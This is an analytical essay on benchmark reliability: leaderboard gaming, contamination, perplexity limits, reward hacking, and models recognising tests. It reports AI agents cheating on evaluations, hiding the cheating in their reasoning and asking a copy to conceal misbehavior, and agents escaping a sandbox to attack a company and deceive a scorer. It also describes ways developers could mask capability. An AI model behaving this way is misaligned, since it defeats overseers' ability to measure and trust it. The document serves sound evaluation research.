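The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer exploits noise by publishing the better of two scores. The intervals were roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% intervals.

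The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation's variance was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. If a model faces equally strong opponents of known strength and there are no ties, its score after n votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes each, the standard deviation is 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good models would be about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, it would be 25 points too high. For a developer to gain 100 points by picking the best of 10 variants, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65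 points, far more than voting noise alone could produce.

Arena also pointed out that the effect of luck on a model's score shrinks as new users vote. If a developer picks a model based on 1,000 votes and it then receives 9,000 more, an initial excess of 22 points shrinks to about 2. Any advantage that reflects voters' real preferences remains. Arena considers it good for developers to select models this way, since a benchmark should help them find their best one. Whether the model is also better at other work depends on how closely Arena's voters resemble the model's other users.

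In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the central problem, which is that a developer can test dozens of models and release the one that scored best. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers test several variants and withdraw them. But if a model was tested before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This corrects for most of the luck in the pre-release score, though readers still can't see the scores of the versions a developer dropped.

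Arena denies that it favoured large companies. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Arena's response matters for fairness, but unequal testing makes the ranking less reliable whatever the reason for it.

### Training on last month's questions

Developers whose models appear in more battles also collect more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so one month's data include some of the next month's test prompts.

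To measure how much such data help, the researchers trained the same small model on three mixtures of data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with another AI model judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
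|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that this experiment involved no human votes and so does not show a gain on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues had relied on a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and the leaderboard's rankings. But a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training which raises one score will raise the other by as much. The MMLU results show that the gain was specific, but a model can become more helpful in conversation without learning more facts.

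The ranking can also go wrong through ordinary distribution shift, without any effort by developers. The Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing users 205 of the 243 models, without listing most of them as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's score still reflects the old mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others as well.

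### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source software project and asks it to change the code. Hidden tests then check the result. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. This subset quickly became a standard measure of progress in AI programming. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

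OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, one of which is faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, while others checked for features that the task had not asked for. The percentage applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had picked because they were hard to pass. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that failed all of those could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

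The other problem is leakage. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark, but not how much that raised their scores.

Faulty tests alone would lower every model's score and might leave the ranking mostly unchanged, but combined with leakage they favor models that have memorized the original fix. Such a model can supply a function name missing from the task description, which a capable programmer who has never seen the task has little chance of guessing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the task did not specify and correctly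 linked it to a later release of the software. Near the maximum score, an extra point may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for its decision, because leakage can make rivals' models look better. But OpenAI's own model was among those it exposed. Scores on the 731 public tasks of its recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation, five months after OpenAI had made it.

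Human reviewers in the Pro audit counted 34.1% of tasks as broken. For 9.4% of tasks, the main fault was a test so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. About 25% had other faults, mostly tests or instructions that could make a correct solution fail. A model that passed every task except that 25% would score about 75%. The best model scored 5 points more, so it must have passed some of those tasks too. It may have guessed what the tests required, inferred it from the surrounding code, or remembered it.

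OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorization in footnotes to scores they were still advertising, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner part of the test. OpenAI's audits fall short of this because the company did not release its verdicts on individual tasks.

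### How much of a score survives on new questions

The most direct check for leakage is a *parallel test*, with new questions written in the same way as the old ones. It is like the unrewarded tests that researchers used to check school scores, but it aims to measure exactly the same thing as the original. Hugh Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), commissioning about a thousand new problems to match GSM8k, a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were better at reproducing the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of a drop.

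A model that scored 80% on the old problems and lost the full 8 points would still have kept nine-tenths of its score. That is reassuring about arithmetic in 2024. But these models are older than the ones OpenAI tested, and a school problem is much easier to imitate than a bug in a large software project.

For programming, Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the questions most similar to their training data than on those least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Familiar kinds of question may be easier, and practice on similar problems can produce real skill, so not all of the gap is leakage. A parallel test avoids the first problem if its new questions are as hard as the old ones.

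In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the benchmark behind much of the progress in image recognition. They followed the original procedure closely, yet models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than to years of competition on the old ones. Models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too, and the gaps between models were wider.

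### Sound rankings from unsound scores

Moritz Hardt, one of the computer scientists behind strategic classification, argues that benchmarks can rank models correctly even where the absolute scores are wrong. The ImageNet result is the best evidence for this view. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about his new book on benchmarking, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are badly flawed but can be fixed. If he is right about the rankings, that would explain how benchmarks have driven progress despite their flaws.

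Score inflation changes a ranking only if it differs between models, as it may on Chatbot Arena, where developers did not all test the same number of variants or receive the same amount of data. The effect depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose inflation varies between developers with a standard deviation of 11 points and is unrelated to skill. Across a wide range of models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the R² between measured and true scores is 0.99. Among a leading group with a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 0.45. Singh and colleagues found four models within 17 points and nine within 38, so an extra 22 points could move a model up about five places.

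Hardt's argument therefore holds up well for the broad order of models, but not for the narrow leads that companies announce. It may hold up slightly better than these figures indicate, because the companies that test most also tend to have stronger models, and gaming distorts a ranking less when the developers of better models also tend to be better at gaming.

Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner showed in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that one family of models can appear better than another just because it had more task-specific training. Their remedy is to train every model on the same relevant data before the test. In the linear model's terms, this makes gaming ability more equal without trying to eliminate gaming. However, outsiders often can't train commercial models, and the extra training can't remove leaked answers that a model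 has already learned.

### Limiting AI by its perplexity

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). Their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed eight days earlier that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

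Developers first train a language model to predict text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The model's log-perplexity on text it has not seen, also called its pretraining loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity itself is e to the power L. At an L of 0.7 it is about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that L fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7.

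A lower loss (L) means a better model, so a developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the first is that developers can change the loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. The second is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. The third is that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

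The figures that oaoage reports, which include scores on a general index of capability, illustrate how much loss can miss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Among these four models, loss explains less than 1% of the variance in the index. The sample is small and covers a narrow range of losses, so loss would probably explain much more of the variance across all models since 2022. But a limit would have to work within a narrow range, among leading models close to it.

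Comparing companies' models by loss per token can mislead even when nobody is manipulating the metric. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 900 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct it.

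Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If 1% of the evaluation's tokens contain that letter and the model gives each a probability of one in a million, each of those tokens adds 13.8 to the total loss. L then rises from 0.70 to about 0.83, which would hide ten months of progress at the 2026 rate. An inspector who looked at the loss token by token would notice this trick, but might not notice a slightly different mix of training data.

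A perplexity limit would meet several of the conditions under which manipulation destroys information. Like a pass mark, it would give developers reason to stop just on the permitted side, so models of different ability would have nearly the same loss. Raising the loss need not be harder for a stronger model than for a weaker one, so the condition that keeps Spence's signals informative fails. Developers probably also differ in how willing they are to manipulate the number. Even if every developer reported its loss honestly, the relation between loss and capability could shift, because reinforcement learning can raise capability while leaving the loss unchanged. OpenAI's 13 data points come from a time when nobody gained from a high loss, so we can't use them to estimate the size of any of these effects.

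Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Davidmanheim thinks the loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but that any limit on pretraining alone is inadequate. Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The extra measures would help only if a developer couldn't use the same trick to make a model look weaker on all of them.

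## What does a score mean when the AI system itself cheats on the test?

A model can raise its own score by cheating during a test, whether or not its developer wants it to. It probably learns to do this in training. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, explains that training reinforces whatever scores well, such as code that passes automatic tests. A model may learn to pass the tests without writing code that works, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

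When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated in some runs. METR's estimate of the model's ability was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs (METR, 2026).

### Measuring ability in hours

These hours are a *50% time horizon*, the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

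The standard calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time. In symbols,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the task length equals h, the probability is one half.

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests in one task and found hidden code that revealed the expected answer in another. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software.

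| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The two larger ones are also far above the length of the longest task, so they depend on extending the fitted curve to lengths nobody has tested the model on.

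### Three ways to count the same runs

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats to pass in the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Dropping the runs with cheating leaves 40 successes out of 70, or 57%.

If the goal is to measure what the model could do without cheating, the 30 runs where it cheated are missing data, because nobody saw an honest attempt. From the data alone, we can tell only that the success rate without cheating is between 40% and 70%. It is 40% if the model cheated only when it was stuck and would have failed all 30 tasks, and 70% if it cheated because that was quicker and could have done them all properly. As with contamination bounds, the width of the range equals the share of bad data.

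Dropping the runs seems like a neutral compromise, but it assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in the runs where it cheated as in the others. That is unlikely if it cheats more on hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long:

| Tasks | Honest successes | Honest failures | Runs with cheating | Success rate without those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short | 35 | 10 | 5 | 78% |
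| 50 long | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |

The totals are the same as before, but the 57% comes from 45 short tasks and only 25 long ones, so it measures performance on an easier test than the one the model took. Weighting short and long tasks equally lowers the figure to 49%, and even that assumes cheating is unrelated to difficulty among tasks of the same length. In the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. This helps explain why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

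Undetected cheating widens the range further. If 5 of the 40 apparently honest successes were also cheating, the lower limit falls to 35%. If 10 of the 30 failed runs were failed attempts to cheat, the model might have solved those tasks by trying properly, and the upper limit rises to 80%.

A small change in the success rate produces a large change in the 50% time horizon, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose all 100 runs are on tasks that take a person 16 hours, and β is 0.6. A success rate of 40% then implies a horizon of about 8 hours, 57% implies 26 hours and 70% implies 66 hours.

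Which figure to use depends on the decision. A company that wants working code needs the lower one, because only 40 of the 70 runs that passed the tests did the job. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities cares more about the upper limit, since counting every cheat as a failure could make a capable model look safe. For comparisons between models, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that exploitable tests effectively penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions. If two models could each solve 40 tasks without cheating, and one passed 30 more by cheating, counting every pass would put that model 30 points ahead.

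METR still reached a view about GPT-5.6 Sol, using evidence from outside the test. Other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This inference seems reasonable, though the benchmark results are useful only if someone checked them for cheating too. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

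### What the confidence interval leaves out

Time horizons were already uncertain for reasons other than cheating. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra discussed an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the estimate was so uncertain because the test had few very long tasks, many of their human completion times were guesses, and the test was almost too easy for the best models.

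With cheating counted as failure, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. The interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has decided how to count cheating, even though it looks more precise than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only these figures would not know that a different decision moves the estimate far outside the interval.

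Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

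METR revised its tests in November. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Abilities that a computer can check, such as coding, are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring capabilities relevant to AI R&D is becoming more difficult.

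Longer tasks should help with the ceiling that Cotra describes. Open-ended tasks give a model no automatic checker to exploit, but someone has to judge the work, which is slow, and work that only looks good can fool the judge. Open-ended tasks may therefore replace one kind of cheating with another that is harder to count.

### How often do models cheat?

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The task requires hacking but sets limits on it. AISI counts any action outside those limits as cheating, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

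All five models tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Allowing for chance, its true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 17%, which is too imprecise to rank the three OpenAI models.

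AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. But with five models from two developers, it could have detected only a very strong link.

An AI monitor read the records of each run and flagged cheating. It may have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. If it missed one case in five, the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 16%. The rates also include failed attempts to cheat, so they do not show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reviews runs by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no cheating that has inflated them, though its reviewers could have missed some.

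Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40%.

Results vary much more widely in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, followed by Grok 4.7 at 50.9% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

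Gray Swan's definition is broader than AISI's because it includes achieving a goal in a way that undermines it. For example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, which some people would call carelessness rather than cheating.

Because there are only 25 scenarios, always cheating in one of them adds 4 percentage points to a model's rate. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% could come from cheating consistently in one scenario or rarely in many, and its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the best few models is uncertain. Gray Swan funds the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it for private evaluations.

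Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

| Source | Kind of task | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking within set limits | 5 | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| Thaman | Multi-step tasks with shortcuts | 13 | 0% | 13.9% |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary work by agents | 20 | 0.8% | 62.8% |

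The tests use different models, tasks and definitions, so averaging their results wouldn't give a general cheating rate. METR thinks the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate describes a model under particular conditions and can mislead in the same ways as any other score.

### Better conduct, or a response to familiar tests?

Some newer models cheat much less than their predecessors. On Gray Swan's test, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Gemini 4 models had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers may have taught these models to respect the purpose of a task. They may also have taught them to avoid the kinds of shortcuts testers look for, or to hide what they do.

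Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which should stop developers from training on them directly. But a developer can write its own scenarios with similar temptations and train on those, so a model could still learn to behave well only on this type of test.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI reported the incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. This concern is not purely hypothetical, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. But it is hard to refute, because both high and low cheating rates can look like bad news. Further tests must therefore produce different results for good conduct and evasion.

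One test of whether a model has learned to avoid cheating in general would use kinds of loopholes it has never encountered. Suppose two models each cheat in 1% of familiar scenarios. If one also cheats in 1% of unfamiliar scenarios and the other in 30%, only the first has learned the general lesson. The loopholes have to be new in kind, because a familiar trick in a new setting would mostly test whether the model recognizes the trick.

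*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in realistic computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a human or AI judge. Efroni varied how much detail the instructions gave about the loophole to find out whether a warning also prevents exploits it doesn't cover. Developers could test training in a similar way by leaving out one kind of loophole and checking afterwards whether the agent exploits it.

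A good result on a test built after the model was trained is stronger evidence than one on a test that existed during training. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which tests it had built after training. The revised card also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Even a new kind of loophole may not distinguish between the explanations if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR considers it impossible to rule out learned evasion with ordinary testing before release, because that would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

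For now, the low rates show that some models rarely take the shortcuts in these particular scenarios. They don't show why.

### When cheating spreads between agents

The calculations so far treated each run as a separate event, but agents that work together can see each other's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that cheating can spread between such agents. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

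Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated, which removes most of the uncertainty about how to count runs.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code instead of copying the teammate's.

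The effect seems to come partly from apparent permission. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. Even without any example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. But permission can't fully explain the effect. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated, perhaps because the example showed them a method that worked.

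Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Neighbours may have had other things in common, such as a problem that was easy to exploit, so the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect.

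Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation than agents that hadn't (70% versus 32%). But the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. This is evidence that its low rate on Gray Swan's test reflects more than familiarity with one set of scenarios, because here it had an example to follow. Its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 4%, and faulty tests are a known type of trap. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

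The main consequence for measurement is that bad data can arrive in clusters. Suppose each agent has a 7% chance of cheating on its own. If 16 agents work separately, the chance that at least half of them cheat is about four in a million, so their median score is almost certainly safe. If they work as a team and all copy the first cheat they see, that chance rises to 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%, so the median fails in most teams even though the agents are no more inclined to start cheating.

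Clustering also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If agents work in teams of 16 and the average correlation between teammates' results is 0.5, the variance of the overall average is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5 times what it would be for the same number of independent agents. Ten such teams provide about as much information as 19 independent agents, so a confidence interval that treats them as 160 independent agents is far too narrow.

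Evaluators can usually keep agents' results independent by running the agents separately, but they have to make sure that the separation holds. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Counting those agents as 1,200 independent results would have been badly wrong, even if each agent's score had looked normal.

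## Can a test be trusted when the measured party can recognise it?

Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The cars passed in the laboratory, but in normal driving some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

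The laboratory's instruments correctly measured exhaust emissions during the test, and regulators used those measurements as a proxy for emissions on the road.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University revealed the gap by measuring emissions on the road. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). A state laboratory also tested two of the cars. The table gives nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the legal limit.

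| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C | Not reported | 1 or less, but about 10 on hilly rural roads |

The road tests began with warm engines, so the extra nitrogen oxides that engines usually emit after a cold start cannot explain the gap. The study did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The results prompted federal and Californian regulators to investigate, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In September 2015, sixteen months after the study, Volkswagen responded to the regulators' demand for an explanation by admitting what the software did.

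A gap between laboratory and road results does not prove that a car recognised the test. Car C, from another manufacturer, also exceeded the limit on hills, but perhaps only because climbing strains an engine in ways the laboratory test does not, which would be ordinary distribution shift.

### A ceiling on the difference

If the measured party's behavior depends only on what it observes, there is a limit to how much worse it can behave in use than under test. Let P(o) be the probability of observing o under test, Q(o) the probability of observing it in use, and f(o) the probability that the party fails after observing it. Since f is the same in both settings,

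failure rate in use − failure rate under test = Σ f(o) × (Q(o) − P(o))

Each f(o) is between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest if the party always fails where Q is greater than P and never fails elsewhere. The sum is then the extra probability that use gives to those observations, which is the total variation distance between P and Q. Therefore

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate under test + total variation distance

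The distance also determines how well anyone could tell the two settings apart. Given an even mix of tests and real cases, the best possible detector guesses "use" wherever Q is greater than P, and it is right with probability ½ + ½ × distance. So

total variation distance = 2 × accuracy − 1

Suppose a party fails 1% of tests. If the best possible detector distinguishes tests from real cases with 60% accuracy, the total variation distance between them is 0.2, and the party could fail in up to 21% of real cases. If the detector is 95% accurate, the distance is 0.9, and the party could fail in up to 91% of real cases.

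The ceiling is a worst case and does not depend on whether the party wants to behave differently. A learner driver can always tell a driving test from an ordinary journey, which puts the ceiling at 100%, yet driving tests are still of some use. However, a measurer whose detector is right 60% of the time has shown only that the distance is at least 0.2, because a better detector might exist and the measured party might have it.

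Even when a test is equally hard to distinguish from real use, the possible failure rate in real use can vary widely. In each row of the next table, the best detector is right 60% of the time and the party fails in 1% of tests.

| What separates tests from use | Highest possible failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| A fifth of tests contain a giveaway that never occurs in use | 1.25% |
| Every case contains a weak clue, normally distributed in both settings | 3.4% |
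| A fifth of real cases contain a sign that never occurs in tests | 20.8% |

In the first row, a party can behave well whenever it sees the giveaway, but the other four-fifths of tests look just like use, so failures that are frequent in use would also show up in those tests. In the last row, the party can fail every time it sees the sign of real use, and no test will reveal this. More generally, if no observation is more than k times as likely in use as under test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate under test. Details that prove a case is real can matter more than the details testers often look for, which make a test seem fake.

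Long tasks make a test easier to recognise because clues add up. If each clue is independent and normally distributed, and gives 60% accuracy by itself, 42 of them together give 95%. An AI agent that spends hours reading files and running commands may come across far more.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if an AI system's behavior can depend on signs of a test, passing the test does not identify how the system behaves elsewhere, because many different systems would have passed. To show that such dependence is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but not when the prompt only implied one. Behavior may differ between the two settings because the system is fragile or because it pursues different aims in each, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. The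 total variation bound limits how much the systems that pass can differ in use.

### Recognizing a test and mentioning it

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. A system with this ability does not necessarily mention the test or behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for open models, whose internal states can encode the difference between tests and ordinary use without any change in behavior. Superficial formatting can also change behavior without any reusable internal representation of a test.

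Evidence of recognition can come from a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on six models. In every model, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that, given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time. This implies a distance of at least 0.22 between the two sets of prompts, so for a party that failed 1% of such tests, the ceiling on its failure rate in deployment would be at least 23%. But a probe may pick up differences in topic or style that the model never uses in its decisions.

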